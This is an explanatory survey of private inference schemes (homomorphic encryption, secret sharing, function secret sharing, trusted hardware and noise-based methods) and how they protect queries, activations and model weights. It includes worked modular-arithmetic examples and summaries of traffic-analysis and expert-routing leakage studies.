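# Comparing private inference schemes on model privacy, intermediate-data privacy, query privacy, accuracy and efficiency

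## What private inference is and what it is meant to hide

Private inference means running a trained machine-learning model on an input while hiding the input, the model's weights, or both from some of the parties involved. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. Research picked up around 2016 with small image classifiers, and since 2022 many researchers have turned to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

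Suppose a hospital wants a diagnostic model to analyze a patient's record. A company has trained such a model and sells access to it, running it on machines rented from a cloud provider. The hospital is the user, the company is the owner, and the cloud provider is the host. Cases like this motivate much of the research. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, mention both hospitals that are not allowed to export their records and cloud providers whose clients will not reveal their queries.

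The hospital wants to hide the record and the answer from the company and the cloud provider. The company wants to hide the weights from the hospital, which might copy them, and from the cloud provider, which has them on its machines. The cloud provider has no secret of its own to protect. Uploading the record would reveal the patient's data, and sending the model to the hospital would give away the company's main asset. Mann, Weinert and colleagues define the problem as this conflict in *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*.

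Ordinary encryption protects the record on its way to the cloud and on the disk, but the machine has to decrypt the record before it can compute on it. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023), an industry white paper from the Confidential Computing Consortium, calls data that is being processed "data in use". *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the prompt, the generated text, the model's working memory and the weights as readable on a rented machine during inference. The host's operating system and anyone with physical access to the machine can read all of this data.

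Sometimes only one party has a secret. Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, protect a drug company's candidate molecules while treating the model and the target protein as public. They say the company may be unable to run the public model itself because it lacks the hardware or a working deployment.

### Inside one transformer layer

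How hard a model is to protect depends on the arithmetic inside it. A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer works on the numbers produced by the layer before it. These numbers are called activations, or intermediate data. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a row of numbers, stacks the rows into a matrix X, and sends X through dozens of layers with the same structure. *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* (Yuan, Zhang and Li, 2023) gives the formulas for one such layer. The table below simplifies them slightly and replaces ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, with GELU, a more complex function common in transformers. W₁ to W₆ are the weights.

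| Step | Formula | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Make queries, keys and values | Q = XW₁, K = XW₂, V = XW₃ | linear |
| Score each word against the others | S = QKᵀ/√d | product of two activations |
| Turn the scores into proportions | A = softmax(S) | nonlinear |
| Mix the values in those proportions | U = (AV)W₄ | product of two activations, then linear |
| Add the input back and rescale | N = LayerNorm(U + X) | nonlinear |
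| Transform each word separately | Z = GELU(NW₅)W₆ | linear, nonlinear, linear |
| Add and rescale again | Y = LayerNorm(Z + N) | nonlinear |

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Processing two inputs separately and adding the outputs gives the same result as processing their sum, and this property matters for privacy. Nonlinear layers lack it. Softmax takes the exponential of every score and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which requires a square root. The network needs these functions because a stack of purely linear layers would be equivalent to one matrix multiplication.

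The product QKᵀ falls between the two kinds. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS*, group it with the linear layers because it consists of additions and multiplications. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, treat it as a more resource-intensive middle case. Q and K both depend on the user's data, so both are secret.

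In ordinary computing, matrix multiplications take most of the work. Das and colleagues stress that under cryptographic protection, the small nonlinear functions between them take most of it instead. Li and colleagues cite one cryptographic baseline in which nonlinear layers took more than 85% of the running time, and another in which they took around 60%.

### The tools

Homomorphic encryption (HE) allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For example, plain RSA encrypts a number m as mᵉ modulo a large public number. Multiplying the ciphertexts of a and b gives aᵉbᵉ = (ab)ᵉ, the ciphertext of ab. Whoever does the multiplication sees neither a nor b. RSA can only multiply, however. In 2009, Craig Gentry found the first scheme that could both add and multiply without limit, which is enough to build any computation.

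With HE, the hospital encrypts the record under a key that only it holds, the host computes on the ciphertext, and the hospital decrypts the answer. Current schemes add a little random noise to each ciphertext. The noise grows with every operation, and the host has to reset it before it corrupts the message, using a computationally heavy procedure called bootstrapping. Neural networks often run under CKKS, a variant of HE for approximate real numbers. Because HE supports only addition and multiplication, designers usually replace softmax and GELU with polynomial approximations, which can reduce accuracy.

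Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. Most MPC systems for neural networks are based on secret sharing. Suppose the hospital's secret is 5 and all arithmetic is modulo 16, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 15. The hospital draws a random number, say 11, and sends it to server A. It sends 10 to server B, so that the two numbers add up to the secret: 11 + 10 = 21, and 21 − 16 = 5. Server A learns nothing about the secret from its 11, because every secret from 0 to 15 remains possible. For example, if the secret were 12, server B would hold 1. Server B learns nothing from its 10 for the same reason.

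Now the hospital shares a second number, 6, by giving 9 to A and 13 to B. Each server adds its two shares modulo 16. A gets 11 + 9 = 20, which is 4, and B gets 10 + 13 = 23, which is 7. These results add up to 11, which is 5 + 6. The servers have added two numbers that neither knows, without exchanging any messages. Multiplying by a number that both servers know is just as easy. To triple the 5, A computes 3 × 11 = 33, which is 1, and B computes 3 × 10 = 30, which is 14, and 1 + 14 = 15.

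A linear layer with known weights only multiplies the secret inputs by known numbers and adds the results, so the servers can evaluate it without communicating. Pentyala and colleagues run such layers this way on real hardware, with arithmetic modulo 2⁶⁴. They store fractions as whole numbers scaled by 2¹⁶, so 1.5 becomes 98,304. When the weights are hidden too, every multiplication involves two secrets, so the servers have to exchange messages.

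They also have to exchange messages to find out whether a number is negative, a test that is basic to many nonlinear layers. On the clock, 8 to 15 can stand for −8 to −1, so that 11 stands for −5. If the secret is 5, A may hold 11 while B holds 10. If the secret is −5, A may hold the same 11 while B holds 0. A therefore can't tell the sign from its own share.

Function secret sharing (FSS) is an MPC method for answering such questions with far fewer messages. *Function Secret Sharing*, by Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai, defines it as a way to split a function into keys. The keys' outputs add up to the function's output, and any incomplete set of keys hides the function. The servers must apply their keys to the same openly known input, so a random mask hides the secret number they are computing on.

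Before the query arrives, a dealer (an extra party that never sees the input) picks a random mask, say 9, and splits it into shares for the two servers. It also writes a table with sixteen rows, numbered 0 to 15. A row holds 1 if its number minus 9, modulo 16, represents a negative number, and 0 otherwise. The dealer splits each entry into two random-looking shares and gives one to each server.

When the secret 5 comes in, the servers add their shares of the mask to their shares of the secret and exchange the results. Both now see 14, but they can't infer the secret from it because they do not know the mask. Each looks up row 14 in its own table. A might find 3 and B 13, which add up to 0 modulo 16, meaning that the secret is not negative. Had the secret been −5, both servers would have seen 4, and their entries in row 4, say 7 and 10, would have added up to 1 modulo 16. Each server ends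 with a share of the right answer, which it uses to continue the computation.

Full tables would be too large to use, since the comparisons in Pentyala and colleagues' system would need 2⁶³ rows. Real FSS schemes instead compress each table into a key with roughly one 128-bit word per bit of input. Each mask and its keys can be used only once, because reusing a mask would reveal the difference between the two numbers it hid. The dealer must therefore prepare new masks and keys for every query.

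Trusted execution environments (TEEs) avoid most of this mathematics. The processor decrypts the record only inside a region that the machine's operator cannot look into. According to Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, the hardware should keep the region's memory encrypted under keys that the host never has, detect tampering with that memory, and sign a measurement of the software it has loaded. This last step, called remote attestation, lets the hospital check what is running before it sends anything.

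The hospital then has to trust the chip's maker. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) adds that TEEs are designed to withstand hostile software and offer much less protection against someone with tools and physical access to the machine. The cloud provider controls the building, so the hospital still relies on the party it is hiding the record from.

### Who takes part

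In the simplest arrangement, which most published systems assume, the model's owner also hosts it, so there are only two parties. In *EncFormer* (2026), which combines HE with MPC, the client holds the input and the decryption key, the server holds the model, and both know the model's architecture. The weights never leave the owner's machines, so only the user could steal them. In systems of this kind, the client has to exchange messages with the server throughout the computation, and Mann and colleagues point out that this exchange reveals the number and types of the layers. Schemes in which the user only sends a ciphertext and waits can also hide the architecture.

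The hospital's case does not fit this arrangement, because the company rents its machines. Yuan and colleagues argue that renting is normal. They built a campus-security chatbot and a car-cabin assistant, and could afford to develop both models but not to serve them to hundreds of thousands of users. They note that OpenAI served ChatGPT from Microsoft's cloud. They therefore split the owner's role into a developer and a server, and assume that these two do not collude. If they did, there would again be only two parties. Yuan and colleagues concede that this split fits badly where one firm both develops and hosts its models, as Google does with Gemini.

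*CENTAUR* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same three parties and makes a separate non-collusion assumption for each secret. It assumes that the developer and the cloud platform do not collude to get the client's data, and that the cloud platform and the client do not collude to get the weights. It needs no assumption against the developer colluding with the client, because together they already hold both secrets.

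Other schemes add a helper, an extra party that the others trust not to collude. The helper may be a dealer, who hands out random numbers beforehand and then leaves, or a second server that computes on shares throughout. Mann and colleagues suggest using two competing cloud providers as the two servers. Some schemes use three or four servers for speed or better protection against cheating, but extra parties do not always make a secret safer. In three-server replicated secret sharing, the servers hold overlapping pieces of the secret, and any two of them can reconstruct it.

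### What the parties might do

Security proofs for private inference assume a type of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees, while a malicious adversary may deviate from the protocol in any way. Most work on private inference, including most of the systems above, assumes semi-honest parties.

The difference is easy to see on the sixteen-hour clock. If server B, holding 10, adds 1 to its share, the hospital computes 11 + 11 = 22 and reads 6 instead of 5, with no sign that anything went wrong. Tampering can also leak data. A host can learn whether a hidden number is positive by corrupting a value that matters only in that case and watching whether the computation fails.

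Xue and colleagues list further attacks open to a malicious host, such as replaying masks meant to be used only once, or swapping data after it has been checked but before it is used. Attestation does not stop these attacks, because it proves which code runs inside the protected module, not whether the unprotected graphics processor beside it multiplied correctly. Li and colleagues are less concerned, writing that a participant who refuses to send data can stop the inference but the data stay private. That is true of refusal, but it does not cover tampering.

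Protecting against malicious parties requires extra checks, which add overhead. Some designs reduce this overhead by trusting some parties more than others. Mann and colleagues describe one such system, MUSE, which assumes a semi-honest server and a malicious client. The reasoning is that clients are more numerous, less regulated and worse protected than service providers.

Non-collusion is a separate assumption, because semi-honest servers can still collude. Servers A and B could follow every step of the protocol, then add their shares, 11 and 10, modulo 16 to recover the hospital's 5. The hospital would never find out. Contracts, competition and the law might prevent this, but the mathematics does not, so the hospital has to judge whether those safeguards protect a patient's record well enough.

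### The five criteria

Private inference schemes differ in what they hide and in what the hiding costs. Five criteria cover most of the difference.

| Criterion | Definition |
|---|---|
| Model privacy | The weights stay hidden from a named party: the user, the host or both |
| Intermediate-data privacy | The activations stay hidden from the parties that do the computing |
| Query privacy | The user's input and answer stay hidden from the owner and the host |
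| Accuracy | How close the answers come to those of the unprotected model |
| Efficiency | How much time, communication and computing one answer takes |

Each of the three privacy criteria is incomplete unless it specifies whom the data are hidden from and what assumption that depends on. Leaving this out matters most for model privacy. Das and colleagues define model privacy as hiding the model from the client, and *EncFormer*'s two-party set-up fits that definition. This would be of limited use to the company in the hospital's case, because if it ran such a scheme on rented machines, the hospital would learn nothing about the weights but the cloud provider would have all of them. No scheme hides what the answers themselves reveal. Mann and colleagues note that a user with enough queries may be able to work out the weights from the replies, whatever cryptography is used.

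Two schemes can both offer query privacy but require quite different kinds of trust. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) describes Themis, a system that runs the language model Llama 3 8B on encrypted prompts. One semi-honest server computes on a prompt that only the client can decrypt, and the weights are public. In *FuseFSS* (2026), the weights are also public unless stated otherwise, and the prompt stays hidden from two servers as long as they do not collude. A hospital that trusts the encryption but doubts that two cloud companies will not collude should prefer the Llama scheme, regardless of speed.

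Luo and colleagues try to hide intermediate data by letting the cloud platform see activations unencrypted but in a secretly shuffled order. A row of 1,280 values has 1,280! possible orders, far too many to try one by one. The shuffle therefore hides the data only if an attacker has no faster way to recover it.

Some information usually falls outside all three criteria. Das and colleagues mention input length, token count and traffic volume, which published systems treat inconsistently. Pentyala and colleagues hide the length of each molecule's description by padding it to a fixed size, 85 or 100 characters depending on the dataset. They guarantee that neither server learns anything about the drug beyond the padded length and the batch size, provided that both servers follow the protocol and do not combine what they see, and that the dealer prepares its random numbers correctly and colludes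 with neither server.

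## Hiding the user's query and answer

A promise that the host learns nothing about the query needs a precise definition, because the host still receives ciphertexts or shares and can see how many arrive and when. *LLMs Can Understand Encrypted Prompt* (2023), which adapts transformers to encrypted computing, requires that the server learn nothing "useful" about the client's data. Cryptographers make "useful" precise by imagining a simulator, a program that is given only the facts the host may know, never the query, and must fabricate every message the host would have received. If no feasible computation can tell the fabricated messages from the real ones, the host learns nothing useful from the real ones beyond the facts it was allowed to know.

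Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, prove this for AR-HE, their system for generating text under CKKS on a single server. The server holds the weights unencrypted and receives the user's public keys and encrypted prompt. Their simulator draws fresh keys and encrypts zeros instead of a prompt. The proof then replaces the real ciphertexts with encrypted zeros one at a time, which gives the bound

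|Pr[D(real) = 1] − Pr[D(simulated) = 1]| ≤ c · Adv

Here D is any program that tries to tell the two apart, c is the number of ciphertexts in the prompt, and Adv is the best advantage over guessing that anyone can gain against one ciphertext. With four ciphertexts, the server's advantage is at most 4 · Adv, which is still negligible. The computation doesn't increase the bound, because anyone holding the keys and ciphertexts could repeat it.

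The bound depends on the assumption that Adv is negligible. The user has to publish evaluation keys, which contain values derived from the secret key, encrypted under that same key. Nobody has proved this safe assuming only that the standard lattice problem behind CKKS is hard, although every CKKS system that multiplies or rotates ciphertexts relies on it.

### Weaker promises

Hiding who sent a query protects much less than hiding the query itself. If the hospital sends its requests through a proxy that removes the hospital's name, the host still reads the record, and a date of birth next to a rare diagnosis may identify the patient.

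Hiding only the input is also not enough, because a reply about the side effects of a particular chemotherapy reveals most of the question. *FESC* (2026), which combines HE with MPC, therefore specifies that its protocol outputs the answer to the client and nothing to the server. Some schemes do not fully hide even the input. *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a comparison of eight ways to protect requests, includes a demonstration in which several servers look up the prompt's words in secret-shared form. The remaining layers then run on unencrypted activations, from which an attacker can often recover the words.

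Meng and Feigenbaum (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving XGBoost Inference*, set out a full privacy goal but deliberately accept weaker privacy because the methods that achieved it were too slow. Their scheme evaluates decision trees, which compare values in the query with thresholds. It encrypts both so that a larger number always has a larger ciphertext, which lets the server follow the tree's branches by comparing ciphertexts. A prediction takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, compared with a millisecond or less without encryption. However, if a hospital sends queries for two patients, the server can tell whose blood pressure is higher.

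A scheme that leaks some information can still have a security proof. Meng and Feigenbaum define the permitted leaks as functions of the data, give the simulator the leaked facts, and prove that nothing else gets out. The hospital can therefore learn little from a security proof until it has read the list of what the simulator receives.

### From the user's device and back

In AR-HE, the hospital's device generates the keys, encrypts the record, and uploads it with about 20 GiB of evaluation keys, keeping the secret key on the device. The server runs the model's layers on ciphertexts and then has to choose the next token without learning which one it is. It computes an encrypted vector with a 1 at the chosen token's position and 0 everywhere else. It multiplies this vector by the whole table of token embeddings (the rows of numbers that represent tokens) and adds the encrypted result to the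 context for the next step. The multiplication uses every row of the table, so the work is the same whichever token is chosen. At the end, the hospital downloads the encrypted vectors and decrypts them.

In earlier HE systems, the server sends the client encrypted scores for each token, and the client decrypts them, picks a token and sends it back encrypted. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) also leaves the choice of token to the client, within a protocol based on MPC. This hides the content equally well, but the client has to stay online while the answer is generated. Kanpak and Unat measured 4.72 hours for 16 tokens from GPT-2, a small model. The server can also count the rounds, which reveals the length of the answer.

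AR-HE hides the answer's true length because it does not stop at the end-of-text token. Testing for that token would require a decryption. If the hospital asks for 200 tokens, it gets 200 and discards any that come after the end-of-text token.

The hospital can still break the guarantee after decrypting. CKKS results contain small errors that depend on the secret key, and a known attack recovers the key from decrypted results that reach the server. Kanpak and Unat therefore assume that the client never reacts to a decrypted value in a way the server can observe. Resending a query because the answer was garbled would violate that assumption.

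Other two-party schemes, including *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *Nimbus* (2024), split each activation into two shares that sum to it. The user holds one share and the model's owner holds the other, so the owner cannot recover the activations by colluding with a third party.

The hospital gives up that protection when it hands all the shares to others, as it does under the three-server replicated secret sharing in *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023). The hospital's 5 might be split into 11, 14 and 12, which add up to 37, or 5 modulo 16. One server holds 11 and 14, another 14 and 12, and the last 12 and 11. Each server lacks one share, but any two together have all three. The owner shares the weights in the same way and may run one of the servers, in which case the query is safe only if neither of the other two helps the owner.

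| Point in the journey | One server, HE | User and owner, shares | Three servers, shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record on the user's device | User | User | User |
| Record on arrival | Nobody without the user's key | Nobody without the user's share | Any two servers together |
| Activations between layers | Nobody without the user's key | Nobody without the user's share | Any two servers together |
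| Answer | User | User | User, or any two servers together |

Schemes with a dealer are also vulnerable to collusion. In *FuseFSS*, a dealer who colluded with either server could subtract the masks and read the activations.

When the system also searches a collection of documents for the model to read, the search can disclose the user's query. Yaluhin (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed existing defences for such systems and found no design that keeps the pipeline confidential from query to answer.

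### What stays visible

Encryption hides a query's content but usually not metadata such as its length. AR-HE reveals to the server the length of the prompt and the number of tokens the user requested. Themis treats sequence length and running time as public, and excludes side channels and memory access patterns from its threat model.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) measured how much an eavesdropper can learn from the size and timing of a chatbot's encrypted packets. TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, hides the text but not these two features. Chatbots stream their answers a token or a few tokens at a time, so the packet sizes follow the lengths of the words. McDonald and Bar Or wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers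 on packet sizes and arrival times and tested them on phrasings held out of the training data.

For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) and recall (the share of conversations about the topic that it flags). McDonald and Bar Or then projected the results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For the same 17 models, an eavesdropper could flag a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

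The projection is less reliable than it looks. At 10% recall, every model has a precision of either 100% or at most 4%. If a fifth of the unrelated questions, about 2,300, served as test data, a single false alarm among them would be a rate of more than four per 10,000 and would lower the projected precision to about 2%. The 100% figure therefore means only that no false alarms occurred in a fairly small sample. McDonald and Bar Or also advise a conservative reading.

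Two fixes helped partially. Adding random padding to each packet lowered the combined score from 97.5% to 92.9% on one model. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8% on another, and by much more on most of the rest. OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft deployed countermeasures between August and October 2025, after McDonald and Bar Or had collected their data.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tried to infer the kind of task instead of a single topic. They sent 60 prompts in six categories, such as summarisation and code generation, to ten open models, 100 times each. From the response traffic alone, their classifiers identified the category of an unseen prompt 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. From the request traffic alone, they were right 51.7% of the time, largely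 because the median request size ranged from 77.5 to 1,388 bytes across categories. These figures may not hold for real use, which is more varied than ten prompts per category.

Neither study attacked a private inference scheme, and the attacks only partly apply to such schemes. AR-HE returns all its tokens together at the end, so an attacker has no stream of word-sized packets to analyze. The prompt's length is still visible, however, and the 51.7% result suggests that length alone can reveal a good deal. Padding every prompt to a common length, as Pentyala and colleagues do for molecules, would hide the length, but the server would then have to compute on the padding too.

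Mixture-of-experts models leak information in another way. Each layer contains several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks one or two of them for each token. This saves computation because the other experts don't run, but a host that can see which experts run learns something about the token. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) reconstructs much of the input from these choices alone. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the leak with a protocol that selects an expert's weights without revealing to the server which expert was chosen.

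In *CipherGenome*, Yang and Liu (2026) measured the routing leak in their own encrypted scheme. They run a 15.1-billion-parameter model of DNA sequences that has 24 layers with eight experts each. The user's machine does the routing and the nonlinear functions, and rented servers do the experts' matrix multiplications on ciphertexts. The servers can see how many tokens go to each expert, which their security proof permits. Given only those 192 counts, and without breaking the encryption, a simple classifier picked the right organism out of 16 bacteria 54.9% of the time for 1,024-token inputs and 78.8% of the time for 4,096-token inputs, against 6.25% for guessing.

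Yang and Liu also tested padding. Raising every expert's count to that of the busiest expert in its layer cut the attack's accuracy to 8.9% on the shorter inputs but left it at 23.3% on the longer ones. On the shorter inputs, this padding took 1.38 times as much encrypted data, and padding that removes the leak completely took 2.71 times as much.

### Adding noise instead

The user can also blur the query and send it unencrypted, which lets the host run the ordinary model at full speed. Local differential privacy measures how much the blurring hides. A random procedure M satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two inputs a and b and any set S of possible messages,

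Pr[M(a) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(b) ∈ S]

One record can be at most e^ε times as likely as another to produce any given message the host receives. At ε = 0, the message carries no information about the record. The factor is 2.7 at ε = 1, about 1,100 at ε = 7, and 3.3 million at ε = 15. If the host initially considers two diagnoses equally likely, the message can make it at most 73% sure of one of them at ε = 1, and at most 99.9% sure at ε = 7.

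For images, the user adds random numbers to the pixels. For text, the user can add random numbers to the embeddings or swap words for similar ones. *LLM-Redactor* swaps each eligible word with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 1.8% at its default of ε = 4, or about nine words in a record with 500 eligible words.

The values of ε also add up. Tian and Tandon (2024), in *Inference Privacy*, prove this for cases where the user sends several independently noised versions of the same input, or adds noise separately to different parts of one input. If the user adds noise to each of 500 words at ε = 4, the guaranteed bound for the whole record is therefore ε = 2,000, which is practically no protection.

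Tian and Tandon also propose a looser guarantee, which has to hold only for inputs within a chosen distance of each other. What it protects depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the number of letters changed, "uninformed" is one letter from "uniformed" and much further from "uneducated", so choosing a small distance would hide the spelling but reveal the meaning.

Adding noise to queries lowers accuracy, and *Recovering Utility in LDP Schemes by Training with Noiseˆ2* (Li, 2024) measures how much of that accuracy a user can recover. The user sends many noised queries, trains a small model locally on the returned labels, and runs that model on the original queries. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this method was about as accurate at ε = 7 as ordinary noising at ε = 15, where the privacy guarantee is weaker by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. With both at ε =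 7, Li's method beat ordinary noising by roughly 20% on pictures of clothing and 9% on texts labelled by emotion. It needs a large batch of queries, so it would not help a hospital with a single record.

Li defends using noise by arguing that encryption and trusted hardware still require trusting the model's provider, since a malicious model could leak its inputs. This is a fair worry about trusted hardware, where the model processes the query unencrypted. It applies much less to HE, where everything the model computes stays encrypted under the user's key.

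### What a table entry has to say

A tick under "query privacy" could stand for any of these schemes. Every privacy entry needs the party and the assumption, and a useful query-privacy entry also includes whether the answer is protected and what the host still sees. For schemes that use noise, it also needs ε and the unit ε applies to, such as a word or a whole query, because ε = 4 per word and ε = 4 per record are very different guarantees. Entries for three of the schemes above could read as follows.

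| Scheme | Query privacy |
|---|---|
| AR-HE, by Kanpak and Unat | Prompt and answer hidden from a semi-honest server, if CKKS is secure with its evaluation keys published; prompt length and number of requested tokens visible |
| DNA model with encrypted experts, by Yang and Liu | Sequence and answer hidden from semi-honest servers, even if all of them collude; number of tokens per expert visible unless padded |
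| Word swapping in *LLM-Redactor* | Prompt blurred at ε = 4 per word; answer and all unchanged words visible to the host |

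## Hiding the model's weights

Most schemes that hide the company's weights hide them only from the hospital, not from the cloud provider. Under HE, the server usually works with unencrypted weights. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) describes the HE systems it benchmarks this way. *Fiona* (2026), which speeds up encrypted inference by limiting each weight to three possible values, also leaves the weights unencrypted. If the server is rented, the cloud provider can copy them like any other file.

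Secret sharing alone does not change this. *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys protocols between a user and a server. In the typical case it describes, the two parties split only the activations into shares, and the server keeps the weights whole.

Das and colleagues counted 49 systems, out of 62 for private transformer inference, that protect both the input and the model. They define model protection as protection from the client, so their count doesn't show whether a host could read the weights in any of those 49 systems.

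| Arrangement | Can the user get the weights? | Can the host get the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| HE, weights unencrypted on the server | Only through leaks in the ciphertexts or the answers | Yes, it holds them |
| Activations shared between user and owner | Not if the user follows the protocol, apart from leaks in the ciphertexts or the answers | Yes, if the owner rents its machines |
| Weights shared among two or three servers | Only by colluding with enough servers, or through the answers | Only if two servers collude |
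| HE, weights encrypted too | Depends on who holds the key | Only with the key |

### What a hidden weight costs

Suppose the weight is 3 and the secret input is 5, with arithmetic modulo 16 as before. If two servers both know the weight, they can multiply it by the input without exchanging messages, because each can triple its own share.

The hospital and the company can't do this between them, because the hospital must not learn the 3. Zeng and colleagues describe the usual solution, in which most of the computation happens before the record arrives. The hospital draws a random number, say 12, and the company draws another, say 6. A cryptographic protocol then gives the hospital 3 × 12 − 6 = 30, which is 14 on the clock, without showing the company the 12 or the hospital the 3. When the record arrives, the hospital sends the company 5 − 12 = −7, which is 9 on the clock. The company computes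 3 × 9 + 6 = 33, which is 1. The hospital's 14 and the company's 1 add up to 15.

The preparation can use HE. The hospital sends an encrypted 12, the company computes 3 × 12 − 6 on the ciphertext, and the hospital decrypts the result. The preparation can also use oblivious transfer, in which one party offers two messages and the other party receives one, without revealing its choice or seeing the unchosen message. If the hospital's random number is a single bit, the company offers −6 for 0 and 3 − 6 for 1, and the hospital takes the message that matches its bit. Longer numbers need more transfers. For a whole matrix, the traffic grows with the number of multiplications and with the bit lengths of both the weights and the activations.

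Now suppose that the company rents its machines and splits the weights too, giving one share to each of two servers that do not collude. Neither server holds the actual weight, 3, any more. If A's shares of the weight and the input are 8 and 11, and B's are 11 and 10, the servers need to compute (8 + 11) × (11 + 10). The expanded product includes 8 × 10, which neither server can compute alone because A has the 8 and B has the 10.

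The standard remedy is a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. It consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c. The servers receive shares of all three before the query arrives, from a dealer or from a protocol they run between themselves. With a = 7, b = 2 and c = 14, the shares might look like this:

| Value | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| w = 3 (weight) | 8 | 11 |
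| x = 5 (input) | 11 | 10 |
| a = 7 | 4 | 3 |
| b = 2 | 9 | 9 |
| c = 14 | 6 | 8 |

Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of w, and its share of b from its share of x. A gets 4 and 2, and B gets 8 and 1. They exchange these numbers and add them up, so both now see d = w − a = 12 and e = x − b = 3. Since w = a + d and x = b + e, the product is

wx = (a + d)(b + e) = c + db + ea + de

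Here that is 14 + 24 + 21 + 36 = 95, which is 15 modulo 16. Neither server computes this sum directly. A uses its own shares of a, b and c to get 6 + 12 × 9 + 3 × 4 + 12 × 3 = 162, which reduces to 2. B does the same with its shares but leaves out the last term, 12 × 3, because it must be added only once. B gets 8 + 12 × 9 + 3 × 3 = 125, which reduces to 13. The results, 2 and 13, are shares of 15.

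The random a hides the weight in d and, like the masks in FSS, must not be reused for a different number.

But the weights stay the same from one query to the next, so the servers can open d once, keep it, and prepare only a new b and c each time. In practice a, b and c are whole matrices. BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million weights that many of these systems use as a test, represents each token by 768 numbers. For 128 tokens and 64-bit arithmetic, each server sends about 0.8 megabytes to multiply the activations by one hidden matrix, whereas it would send nothing if the matrix were known.

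Most of the overhead of hiding the weights comes from preparation. Two servers without a dealer can generate triples by oblivious transfer, which takes less computation, or by HE, which takes less communication. Zeng and colleagues warn that preparation accounts for most of the total traffic in such systems, so a paper that reports only the online phase leaves out most of this overhead.

Three servers can multiply hidden numbers without triples. In *Mosformer* (2025), by Cheng, Xia and colleagues, the owner splits the weights and the user splits the input as in *PUMA*, so each server holds two of the three pieces of every number. The input 5 is again 11 + 14 + 12, and the weight 3 might be 6 + 9 + 4. The server with the first two pieces of each computes 11 × 6 + 14 × 6 + 11 × 9 = 249, which is 9 modulo 16. The other two do the same with their pieces and get 2 and 4. Together the servers compute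 each of the nine cross-products exactly once, so the results add up to the product, 9 + 2 + 4 = 15. Each server then adds a random mask to its result, chosen so that the three masks cancel, and sends the masked result to a neighbour, so that every server again holds two pieces. Hiding the weights this way requires each server to send one short message for each number in the output.

### Encrypting the weights as well

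HE has a similar gap between known and hidden weights, and a simplified scheme shows why. Suppose the hospital's secret key is 7. To encrypt 5, it draws a random number, such as 6, and computes 5 − 6 × 7 = −37, which wraps around to 11. The ciphertext is the pair (11, 6), and the hospital decrypts it by computing 11 + 6 × 7 = 53, which wraps around to 5. Real ciphertexts contain polynomials with thousands of coefficients instead of single numbers, and they include noise that stops an attacker from solving for the key.

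A host that knows the weight multiplies both halves by 3 and gets (33, 18), which reduces to (1, 2) modulo 16. This decrypts to 1 + 2 × 7 = 15. The ciphertext stays the same length, and the host doesn't need the key.

If the weight is encrypted too, say as (4, 9), the host has to multiply two expressions that contain the unknown key k:

(11 + 6k)(4 + 9k) = 44 + 123k + 54k²

On the clock this is 12 + 11k + 6k², a ciphertext with three parts. With k = 7 it comes to 383, which is 15 on the clock. Another such multiplication would make the ciphertext longer, so the host first shrinks it back to two parts, a step called relinearisation. For this it needs an evaluation key that contains k² in encrypted form. According to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026), multiplications and the key and scale adjustments that go with them often account for most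 of the computation in HE, and multiplying two ciphertexts takes more computation than multiplying a ciphertext by a plaintext.

The gap has narrowed for large matrices. *Plaintext-Ciphertext Matrix Multiplication and FHE Bootstrapping* (Bae, Cheon and colleagues, 2024) reduces the product of a known and an encrypted matrix to ordinary unencrypted matrix multiplications, plus steps before and after that take comparatively little computation. *Ciphertext-Ciphertext Matrix Multiplication* (Park, 2025) does the same for two encrypted matrices, and multiplies two 4096 × 4096 matrices in 85.2 seconds on one processor thread.

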